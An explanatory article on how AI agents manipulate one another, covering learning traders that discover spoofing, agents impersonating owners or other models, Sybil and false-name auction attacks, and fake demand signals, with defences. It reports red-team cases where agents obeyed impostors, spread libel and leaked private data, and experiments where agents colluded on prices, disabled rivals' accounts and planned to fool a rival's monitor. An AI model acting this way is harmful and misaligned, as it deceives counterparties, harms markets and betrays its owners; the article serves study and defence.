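# Strategic manipulation between AI agents within the rules: impersonation, false data and poisoned training

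## What manipulation between AI agents is, and what counts as the rules

Strategic manipulation between AI agents occurs when one AI system changes another's behavior to its own advantage by exploiting how the other forms beliefs or learns. It can arise in any multi-agent system, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines as a network of two or more autonomous agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact through messages or a shared environment. Markets, negotiations, web searches and shared software projects are all examples. The manipulator can often succeed through ordinary moves such as orders, messages and listings, without breaking into anything.

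*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulates a stock market with about a thousand automated traders, ten of which forecast short-term price moves by reading the order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Byrd added a scripted trader that bought shares, placed bids just below the highest current bid, waited while others mistook those bids for demand and pushed the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. This is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. Byrd then replaced the scripted trader with a learning program whose only reward was profit, less a small fee for each request to the exchange. The program learned to behave in much the same way. A detector trained on the scripted spoofer's orders scored its activity at 0.76 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, against zero for an honest policy. At its best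 order size, the program made about $121,000 per simulated day, mostly at the expense of the ten traders that read the order book, compared with about $400 for a version that could only buy, sell or wait.

Not every trading agent drifts this way. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, legitimate trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, and the only conduct alerts came from orders that traded against the model's own orders. Asked outright for a spoofing schedule that would evade surveillance, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. That test covered only one model and one prompt, and simple search programs in the same study found order schedules that evaded the conduct rules.

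### How agents act and learn

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as sending messages, placing orders or running code. Its policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Some agents keep a fixed policy, while others revise theirs in a training loop, a repeated cycle of gathering data or experience and updating on it.

Byrd's program is a reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error. At each step it observes a state s (here a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds shares or has open orders), picks an action a, and receives a numerical reward. Its method, Q-learning, estimates how good each action is in each state:

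Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

R is the immediate reward, P the probability that the action leads to a new state s′, V the value of being in that state, and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The learner isn't given P, so it tries actions, records what follows, adjusts its estimates and comes to favour actions that have brought reward. The other traders' reactions to a fake bid are part of what follows, so a program with no concept of a rival can still learn to exploit one. A rival can also teach a learner bad lessons just by how it plays.

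A language-model agent gets its policy differently. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then use worked examples and rewards for good answers to train it to follow instructions. Software around the model makes it an agent. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), a study of web agents, describes a cycle in which the software assembles a context at each step from the user's request, outside data such as web pages, background knowledge and the history of the interaction. The model, which stays the same throughout, chooses an action based on that context. The action changes something in the world, and the result goes into the next context.

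Agents are vulnerable because the model receives its owner's orders and strangers' words together, as text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) used replicas of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, chosen because users can write much of the content. A product review or a profile biography can carry an injection.

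### Manipulation and deception

Manipulation is changing another agent's behaviour to one's own advantage by exploiting how it forms beliefs or learns, rather than by informing or paying it. There is no consensus definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which focuses on human victims, sorts existing proposals along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence its target, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. A definition based on advantage requires only the incentive. This suits artificial victims, since it is unclear what it would mean to hide something from a pricing script's awareness.

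Deception is narrower than manipulation. It means intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not itself believe. "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (Francis Ward and three co-authors, 2023) defines it formally, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates that definition in words. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe it to be true. S can deceive T without lying, for example through a true statement, an omission or a market order.

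"Belief" and "intention" need definitions that can apply to a program. On this account, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed it to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy. To test this, one can suppose the outcome were guaranteed and ask whether some other policy would then have served just as well. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if the payout were guaranteed, so he intended to get the payout. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

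Byrd's market is a harder case than Bob's. The book-readers trade on the balance of bids and offers, so they act as though buyers of the stock outnumber sellers, and the fake bids make that false. But a trader that merely counts bids would act the same whether or not these particular bids will stay until someone fills them, so it has no identifiable belief about that more exact proposition. Whether the victim was deceived therefore depends partly on how precisely the falsehood is worded. The learner lacks a belief in the demand only in the narrow sense that none of its yes-or-no inputs represents demand.

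The main difficulty is deciding whether a learner that places fake bids intends to raise the price. If the price were certain to rise without the fake bids, a learner trained in that market should stop placing them, because each request incurs a fee and a bid might fill by accident. By that test, the price rise was the reason for the policy. But a learner already trained in the original market, with its policy frozen, would keep placing fake bids if moved into this one. If there is any intention, it belongs to the training loop that selected the policy, not to the moment of placing an order.

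*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) provides a useful scale for this. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. The trading program looks most like the dog. Researchers could test this by making the other traders sceptical and seeing whether the program keeps bidding.

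Language models create other problems for the test. Ward, MacDermott and their co-authors told GPT-4, then a leading model, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead, as it would if it intended the user to say "banana". The test failed with another prompt. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed to the model what the text was, or made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. Smith and colleagues describe a more general problem, which is that a model's apparent beliefs shift with its context and its goals are also uncertain,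 so an observer has to infer both from behaviour alone. They think agents may be easier to interpret than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

One solution is to leave intention out of the definition. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts as deception any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives. By this definition the trading program clearly deceives, but so does the stick insect. Ignoring intention hardly matters for measuring harm to the victim, but it matters a good deal for assigning blame or predicting what the agent will do once its victim grows suspicious.

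### Four layers of rules

Whether an act is within the rules depends on which of four layers is meant: the environment's software, the agent's instructions, the platform's terms, or the law. An act is within the rules at a given layer if it breaks no constraint in force there.

If an agent ran Byrd's spoofing routine on a futures exchange, the exchange's software would accept every order and cancellation, since each is valid by itself. Software can add checks, but it applies them literally. Nandi and colleagues describe a gate that checks one order at a time, so it rejects a single order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price. The agent's instructions wouldn't forbid spoofing either if its owner asked only for profit.

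The platform's terms forbid spoofing, which means placing orders with intent to cancel them before execution. CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026), a notice to traders on its four American exchanges, bans such orders and messages meant to mislead other participants. It also bans reckless disregard for orderly trading, which could cover a firm that deployed a learning program without checking its behavior. The law may be more lenient. The US Commodity Exchange Act bans "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", but Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes reckless conduct from this ban, so spoofing that a program discovered by itself may escape it. The software and the instructions therefore allow orders that the exchange's terms forbid and whose legal status is uncertain.

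An agent can also break its owner's instructions without breaking the exchange's rules or the law. This happens, for example, if its owner has told it to hold no more than 30 contracts and it buys a thirty-first.

### Persuasion, collusion and force

Persuasion, like manipulation, changes what another agent does. Starace and colleagues count influence as persuasion if the influencer acts as though its claim were true, and as deception if it doesn't. Carroll and colleagues add that the target of persuasion generally knows that someone is trying to change its mind. A sales agent that cites accurate test results to recommend a laptop is persuading. If it knows the laptop is slow and quotes the one test the laptop wins so that a buying agent will infer that it is fast, it is deceiving, even though every sentence is true.

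Agents can collude without misleading each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had identical wholesale costs and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. When they had no channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. The collusion harms customers through higher prices rather than false beliefs.

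Breaking into a system, or locking a rival out of one, acts on the victim's machine rather than its beliefs. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had access to the same server, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different language. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. One agent also planned to deceive a rival by having its program report itself as the rival's version, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it running.

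### When and how a rival can reach an agent

Influence during training changes the policy itself, so every copy of the resulting model carries the change, and nobody will find it by reading the agent's instructions. Many agents also keep a memory of notes, past conversations or documents between tasks, which the software feeds into later contexts. A false entry in this memory doesn't change the model, but it returns whenever the agent retrieves it. A rival can also influence an agent through what it is currently reading, and that influence usually ends when the text drops out of the context. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested agents with one, three or five malicious passages among the ten they retrieved, and measured how often they were wrong when they gave a verdict.

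These times sometimes overlap. An agent that finds a false document in a searchable library reads it as current information, but researchers at Google DeepMind class such documents as an attack on memory and learning, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*. Byrd's fake bids affected what the book-readers saw at that moment. If the book-readers had been learning, the bids would also have entered their training.

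An AI agent can manipulate others in five ways. It can falsify its identity, posing as someone else or as a crowd. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) examined a single language-model agent that ran fraudulent listings under many names. It can send false signals, meaning actions that others read as evidence, as the spoofer does with its bids. It can make false statements. Anthropic, for example, had a listening agent depend on reports from four scouts, one of which lied. It can choose moves for their effect on how another player learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Finally, it can poison data, which means placing material in the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves worse or differently. This material may include the agent's own outputs if a rival uses them for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

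## Impersonation and false identities

An agent that meets a stranger online usually has four kinds of evidence about the stranger's identity: a display name, an account, a writing style, and whatever the stranger claims about itself. All four are easy to fake. Many platforms let users choose display names that are already in use. Opening an account takes minutes, and someone who takes over an old account also gets its owner's reputation. Language models can imitate a writing style from a few samples, and the stranger can claim anything.

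What an impostor gains depends on whom it impersonates. It can control an agent by posing as the owner the agent obeys, or learn the plans that teammates share by posing as one of them. An impostor that poses as several strangers at once can outvote real participants, make a false claim look confirmed or, in some auctions, pay less.

Asking someone questions is a poor way to verify their identity. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama) "I am your developer", and all five rejected the claim. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to verify it by questioning them. Claude refused. ChatGPT wrote questions that a developer could answer, but said that good answers would only demonstrate knowledge. A model that fails here invents a technical test, grades the answers itself, and accepts a pass as proof of the identity it had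 just rejected.

### The GLM-5 agent that said it was Claude

False claims of identity can also be honest mistakes. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the company's Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete. In a team round in February 2026, two agents running on GLM-5, a Chinese model, and two running on Anthropic's Claude had to find their teammates. One of the GLM-5 agents said that it was Claude. A Claude agent that believed this could have given a competitor information it would give a partner, such as prices or supplier names.

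The claim may have been a lie, since the agent was competing against the Claude agents and stood to gain if one of them took it for a teammate. But by Ward and colleagues' definition, it deceived them only if it did not believe that it was Claude, and there are good reasons to think it might have believed that.

Models often get their own identity wrong. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, and some made more than one claim. The paper suggests that this happens because text from these prominent companies dominates the material that other developers use to fine-tune their models. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test whether models keep a consistent identity and found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. One user of a later version of GLM-5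 reported that it insisted it was Claude during ordinary work, when it had no one to deceive. It would not accept a correction but was willing to look up the answer in a configuration file.

The false identities recorded in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) could be deliberate disguises or mere guesses. The study set traps for agents that carry out cyberattacks, and some of the traps included a question about which model the agent was. Fifteen models, each running in four software frameworks, gave 16,925 answers, of which 7,854 named some other model. The most common false names look more like guesses than disguises. Of the top ten, six were retired models and two were placeholders, one of them a single letter. Those ten names account for only about a seventh of the false answers, so the rest could include more deliberate choices, since an attacking agent might well want to hide its identity.

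There is also some evidence against confusion. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. Models without this step did not seem to clearly recognise what they were. However, all four reasoning models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If training text pushes other companies' models towards wrongly answering "Claude", the same text will push a Claude model towards the right answer.

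The agent's other behaviour could help show whether it was lying or confused about its identity. A liar would have no reason to tell its own GLM-5 partner that it was Claude, while a confused agent would tell everyone and might give its own information to the wrong team. Without such evidence, confusion seems somewhat more likely, because the mistake is common and also occurs when the model has nothing to gain. Whether the claim was a lie or a mistake would make little difference to a Claude agent that had already shared its prices.

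An owner can also deliberately make a model impersonate another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested models whose standing instructions began with a line such as "You are model XX". The models generally gave the false name instead of the one they had learned in training, although some occasionally contradicted it. A model's stated name is therefore weak evidence of its identity, even if the model is sincere.

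### Posing as an agent's owner

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, memory files, control of their own virtual machines and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make them misbehave. The impostors were people, but they needed only a chat or email account, which an agent can also have.

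One target was Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, whose owner was called Chris. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked for privileged actions in a channel where Ash already knew them. Ash refused because the researcher's Discord user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not the owner's. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and judged the researcher's identity mainly by name and tone. It followed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character description, and it also changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

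Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner before this attempt worked. The study aimed to find out whether such failures can happen, so it does not estimate how often they do. The research team had also ignored a recommendation from the makers of OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents, to keep untrusted people out of an agent's channels.

After the two weeks, another researcher reused the trick to spread a libel. Posing as Chris, the researcher told Ash that a named person was threatening Chris and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented it. Within minutes, recipients were asking about the email. They had no reason to doubt the sender, since the email did come from Ash.

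Two other agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an impostor but checked the claim badly. A researcher wrote to them from a personal email address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents called this social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. They then messaged Andy's Discord account for confirmation and treated the reassuring reply as proof. A thief in control of the account would have given the same reply. The agents also treated their agreement with each other as reassurance, although both were relying on that one account.

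When the researcher offered photographs and answers to personal questions, Doug objected that this would let the claimant define what counted as proof. That reasoning is sound, but following it would leave an owner who really had lost both accounts unable to regain control.

### Borrowed reputations and invented auditors

An attacker can also work through agents that other agents already trust. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. Each agent's reputation score depended on other agents' votes, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. By the time of the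 tests, the agents had weeks of conversation history.

In one test, the attacker persuaded a trusted agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few others to upvote the post and add made-up support. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that had posted the warning. Some agents invented their own evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, and nothing on the forum connected it to the accusation. The trusted agent's owner had neither written nor approved the post but bore the risk to its reputation.

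In another test, the attacker exploited an agent's caution by registering three accounts with official-sounding names, which the platform's ordinary sign-up process allowed. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Each account wrote to the agent about the same invented audit, in different words and at slightly different times, and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. An agent that contacted them to verify the story would therefore be contacting the attacker again.

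Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with a report that named five agents it had exchanged private messages with, summarised each conversation, and listed times and message counts. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Some refused, including one that replied "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research does not give the share of agents that complied, so it is unclear how common refusals were.

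In a third test, the attacker gave an agent acting in good faith the invented role of "onboarding buddy" to another agent, and told it to ask about that agent's setup and report back. This go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which did not mention the attacker. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed everything on. Checking the go-between's identity would not have exposed the attacker, because the go-between was who it claimed to be.

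The last attack spread by itself. The attacker sent one agent a message framed as a relay game, with instructions to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory, and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The victims' owners paid for the more than 100 language model calls it used. After the first step, each victim received the request from another agent on the platform, with no sign of the attacker.

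Agents on the platform also developed some resistance to attacks. One agent's privacy manifesto became a top post, and other agents, including some new ones that had not faced an attack before, later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had previously worked. Popular posts had spread the false accusation in much the same way, so the agents' readiness to follow one another could help or harm them depending on who posted first.

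### One bidder under two names

False identities can also pay when nobody trusts anybody, because some rules treat each name as a separate participant. The standard example is a combinatorial auction, which sells several items at once and lets bidders make offers for bundles. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, runs such an auction in two steps. It first finds the allocation with the highest total of accepted bids. Each winner then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

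payment = (the best total for the others if this bidder were absent) − (the total the others get with this bidder present)

A bidder's offer affects whether it wins but not how much it pays if it wins. Therefore, if each bidder uses only one name, its best strategy is to bid what the items are worth to it, whatever the others do.

Suppose X values items A and B at 8 as a pair, Y values the pair at 6, and neither wants just one item. If both bid honestly, X wins the pair and pays 6, because its presence reduces the value Y receives from 6 to 0. X makes a profit of 2, and Y gets nothing and pays nothing.

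Now suppose Y enters as two bidders. Y1 bids 8 for A alone, and Y2 bids 8 for B alone. X still bids 8 for the pair. The separate bids total 16, so Y1 and Y2 win.

- **Y1's payment:** Without Y1, the best total for the others is 8, either from X taking the pair or from Y2 taking B. With Y1 present, the others also get 8, from Y2. Y1 pays 8 − 8 = 0.
- **Y2's payment:** By the same calculation with A and B exchanged, Y2 pays 8 − 8 = 0.

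Y receives a pair worth 6 and pays nothing. The seller's income falls from 6 to 0, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

The trick works because the mechanism tests the removal of only one name at a time. If Y1 alone left, Y2's bid would still match X's, so Y1 appears to cause the others no loss. The same is true of Y2. Only removing both would reveal the loss to X. If Y instead bid 16 for the pair under a single name, it would win but pay 8 for something worth 6 to Y.

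Y can also profit from false bids below 8. If the false bidders offer a and b, each no more than 8 but together more than 8, their combined payment is (8 − b) + (8 − a) = 16 − a − b. Two bids of 5 would cost Y 6 in total, which leaves no profit. Two bids of 6 would cost 4, and two bids of 8 would cost nothing.

Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019) point out in *VCG Under False-name Attacks* that the fraud carries some risk. Suppose a third bidder, Z, offers 7 for A alone. Y1 and Y2 still win. But without Y1, Z would take A and Y2 would take B, for a total of 15, so Y1 now pays 15 − 8 = 7. Y2 still pays nothing. Y has paid 7 for a pair worth 6, when an honest bid would have lost the auction and cost nothing.

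In *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) call an auction false-name-proof if no bidder can ever gain by using extra names. VCG is not false-name-proof, and they proved that no combinatorial auction can be both false-name-proof and Pareto efficient, which here means always giving the items to the bidders who value them most. A seller who wants complete protection therefore has to accept that items will sometimes go to bidders who value them less, or stay unsold.

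They also found that VCG is safe if no bidder ever adds more to the best achievable total when other bidders join. The example violates this condition. With only X present, the best total is 8, and adding Y2 leaves it at 8. With X and Y1 present, the best total is also 8, but adding Y2 raises it to 16. This happens because A and B are worth more to X together than separately, which is the usual reason for allowing bids on bundles.

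### Defences and their costs

A simple defence against the attack on Ash is to put the owner's fixed Discord ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. Shapira and colleagues note that this only works on Discord. Digital signatures can work across platforms. The owner's software signs each message with a secret key, and the agent's software checks the signature with a matching public key. An impostor can copy the owner's name and style but can't produce the signature without the secret key.

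Abbas and Xu argue that a component outside the model must make this check, and that nothing the model writes in a conversation should be able to change the result. Otherwise an impostor could persuade the model to accept a new key, much as it might persuade the model to accept a quiz.

Owners can lose their signing keys or have them stolen, so a system needs a way to replace keys, which an impostor can try to exploit. A strict system would treat a locked-out owner as Doug treated the supposed Andy. Signatures also would not have stopped the false accusation on Microsoft's platform, because the trusted agent really did post it. A valid signature from a GLM-5 agent would show which key signed the message, but not which model wrote it. The company running the model would have to confirm that, and the other agents would have to trust the company.

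Signatures also do not prevent prompt injection. An agent may correctly identify its owner and still follow an order hidden in a web page. Shapira and colleagues regard this as a structural weakness that remains even with an authentication layer.

Public standards for agent identity were at an early stage in 2026. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose priorities included identity, authorization and security. Shapira and colleagues doubt that writing a standard will be enough, and leave open whether current agents can support one.

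A shared standard for signing messages would still let one party pose as many, because anyone can create three keys as easily as three accounts. Preventing this requires proof of who owns each agent, such as a link to a verified person or company. The platform can then count owners instead of accounts. The three auditors would have appeared as one party, and the auction could have treated Y1 and Y2 as one bidder. However, participants give up some privacy, and people without accepted documents may lose access. The platform also has to decide how to treat companies under common control, and it can't easily stop someone from paying others to register on their behalf.

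Charging for each name avoids identity checks but can drive out honest bidders. In the example auction, Y earns 6 by using two names, so the fee would have to reach 3 per name to eliminate that profit. But X earns only 2 against an honest Y and would lose money if the fee were above 2. Charging only for additional names would be fairer, but the auctioneer would first have to know which names belong to the same bidder.

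Microsoft Research recommends that platforms limit how far and how fast messages can travel, quarantine suspicious ones, check that apparent witnesses are independent, and record which agent told what to whom. Such records could have led investigators from the "onboarding buddy" back to the attacker, but they also expose private conversations to whoever runs the platform. Limits on forwarding slow down useful messages along with harmful ones. Microsoft Research also recommends that agents treat messages from other agents as untrusted and not believe a claim merely because several agents repeat it.

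Auction designers can also change the rules so that false names bring no advantage. The simplest way is to sell everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Y's false names would then be useless, because Y would have to pay at least 8 to win the pair. But if one buyer offered 7 for A and another offered 7 for B, X would still win the bundle, producing a value of 8 instead of the 14 that separate sales would have produced. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a rule that also resists false names and did better than the single bundle in simulations, though it does not guarantee an efficient result.

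Gafni and colleagues cite a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any false-name-proof auction of m items achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value in the worst case. That limit is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine.

Plain VCG may therefore be the better choice where using false names is unlikely to benefit bidders. Gafni and colleagues studied auctions of two identical items in which each bidder wants either one item or both, and knows only how likely the others are to want one rather than both. With two bidders, if the chance of wanting only one item is at least two thirds, bidding honestly is the best response to an honest opponent, however the bidders' values are distributed. With three or more bidders, no threshold works for every distribution, so a seller would need to know something about how much the bidders value the items.

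## Misleading signals: fake demand, decoys and baiting moves

Agents often can't observe the facts that matter most to them, such as how many customers want a product or whether a competitor's costs have risen, so they infer those facts from what others do. For example, a rush of orders suggests strong demand. This inference works only while actions depend on the facts, so a rival can exploit it by taking the same actions when the facts are different. The rival can do this without using a false name or sending a message.

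### How fake demand changes a belief

Suppose a retailer's agent decides each week whether to order a pallet of some product. The pallet costs 60. It brings in 100 if demand is high and nothing if demand is low, and the two are equally likely. Before deciding, the agent can look at the supplier's public list of orders. Heavy buying appears there with probability 0.8 when demand is high and 0.2 when demand is low. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the chance that demand is high once the agent has seen heavy buying:

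P(high | heavy buying) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%

When the chance of high demand is 80%, the pallet is worth 80 on average, so the agent orders it and expects to make 20. This happens in the half of all weeks when heavy buying appears. In the other weeks the chance is only 20% and the agent orders nothing, so its profit averages 10 a week.

Now the supplier starts to place orders that it will later cancel. It does this in half of the low-demand weeks in which heavy buying would not have appeared. The probability of heavy buying when demand is low rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the right belief falls:

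P(high | heavy buying) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%

An agent that still believes the 80% figure now orders in seven weeks out of ten. It makes 40 in each of the four weeks when demand is high and loses 60 in each of the other three, so its average result drops from a profit of 10 a week to a loss of 2.

An agent that knows about the fakes avoids the loss but can't recover the old profit. A 57% chance of earning 100 doesn't justify paying 60, and in weeks without heavy buying the chance is only a third, so the agent never orders. The list is now useless for this decision to this agent and any other retailer with the same costs. The supplier suffers too, because nobody believes the heavy buying that is real.

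The supplier would do better by faking heavy buying less often. If it did so in slightly under five-twelfths of those weeks, the correct belief would stay just above 60%, and even a fully informed retailer would keep ordering, though it would make almost no money.

### Spoofing a simulated order book

Spoofing applies the same trick to a financial market. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated a market for one security, partly to find out whether traders would keep using the order book when someone was placing fake orders in it. The market had 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each with imperfect information about the security's value. Some ignored the book and priced their orders from their own estimates of that value. The others tracked which recent orders had led to trades, used this record to estimate the chance that an order at each price would succeed,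 and chose the price with the highest expected profit.

The spoofer kept a bid for 200 units one price step below the highest genuine bid. In the 28-trader market, each side of the book normally held about 12 orders. The ordinary traders traded single units and the spoofer could move its bid instantly, so nobody could fill it.

The researchers ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, identical except for the spoofer. Prices rose in every environment. In the smaller markets, the book-readers together lost an average of 184, while the traders that ignored the book gained 19. These sums are small compared with the best possible total gain from trade, about 18,400. Spoofing also added little to the profit of a trader that bought low and sold high, raising it from 201.8 to 206.1.

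Spoofing was far more profitable in Byrd's market than in that of Wang, Hoang and colleagues, probably because Byrd's traders who read the order book relied on short-term signals from it. The order-book readers in the other market also had their own estimates of what the security was worth, and these improved as trading went on.

Next, the researchers let the ordinary traders change strategy until none could gain by switching. Fewer traders now read the book, but in most environments some still did because its genuine information was worth the risk, and their presence kept spoofing worthwhile. Spoofing usually reduced the traders' total gains, though markets with some book-readers still did better than markets with none.

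Spoofing is less profitable in markets with plenty of genuine orders. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a market maker, a dealer that continually offers both to buy and to sell, and varied the spacing of its offers. The spoofer's fake bid was fixed, and in one version a learning program chose the price of the spoofer's genuine sale. When the dealer's offers were closely spaced and near the security's value, spoofers earned much less and came to behave more like ordinary traders.

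The best-known case outside simulations is that of Navinder Sarao, a trader whom the US Department of Justice charged in 2015. He allegedly used an algorithm to place about $200 million of orders betting that the market would fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Gu and colleagues put the profit at $40 million.

### Learning traders that find manipulation unaided

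Unlike Byrd's learner, some programs have found manipulation that involves only real trades. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied a trader that starts with no holdings, has 21 chances to buy or sell, and must finish with none. It can make a reliable profit only by moving the price.

In the model, the price moves less than proportionally with the size of a trade. In the main setting, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. If buying one unit raises the price by one step, ten such purchases raise it by ten steps, while a single sale of ten units lowers it by about 1.26 steps. A trader can therefore drive the price up with small purchases, then sell in larger blocks before it has fallen far. Each trade also carries a direct cost that grows with the square of its size, so the scheme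 is profitable only if the trades stay small.

The learner was not told this rule and saw only the results of its own trades. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a program that knew the correct formula but had to estimate its constants from the same amount of data. The learner made more money when prices were moderately volatile. When prices were calm, the program made more because its estimates were so accurate, and when prices were very volatile, neither found a way to profit. The study's market uses a formula to stand in for other traders' reactions, so it contains no traders who could become suspicious.

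In slides titled *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) reach a similar conclusion for learning algorithms in general. In their model, each action is harmless by itself, and manipulation arises only when the algorithm takes the actions in a particular order. They find that conditions on Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, favour this kind of learning.

### Making fake orders costly or useless

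A fake order works because it costs almost nothing. In the retailer example, each fake rush of orders sells at most one extra pallet, so a cancellation fee larger than the supplier's profit on a pallet would stop the fakes. But honest traders often cancel orders too. Wang, Hoang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, half of them within a second. Critics argue that cancellation fees would discourage dealers from keeping offers available and could slow a market's recovery from a crash.

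Randomised clearing also makes fake orders riskier. The exchange collects orders and matches them at an unpredictable moment, so a spoofer can't be sure of cancelling in time. Gu and colleagues found a related effect in continuous trading, where spoofers that acted less often were more likely to have their fake bids filled. Random timing does little against bids priced too low to be filled, and it makes honest traders wait.

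An exchange can also hide part of the order book. Wang, Hoang and colleagues tested a market that concealed the best one, two or four price levels on each side. The spoofer then had to place its bid further from the current price, where it influenced others less, and could no longer see how many genuine orders were ahead of its own. This made spoofing rarer in most of the markets. Hiding one or two levels left traders better off when the security's value fluctuated moderately, but in the most volatile market the lost information hurt them more than spoofing did. A spoofer could place small test orders to expose the hidden levels, but the effort and the accidental purchases generally outweighed the gains.

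Traders can protect themselves by ignoring orders at the price level just behind the best bid, where spoofers usually place fake ones. In the same simulations, this cost traders little when nobody was spoofing. Once traders could choose to ignore that level, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total gains. The spoofer could move its orders to another level, but they had less effect there.

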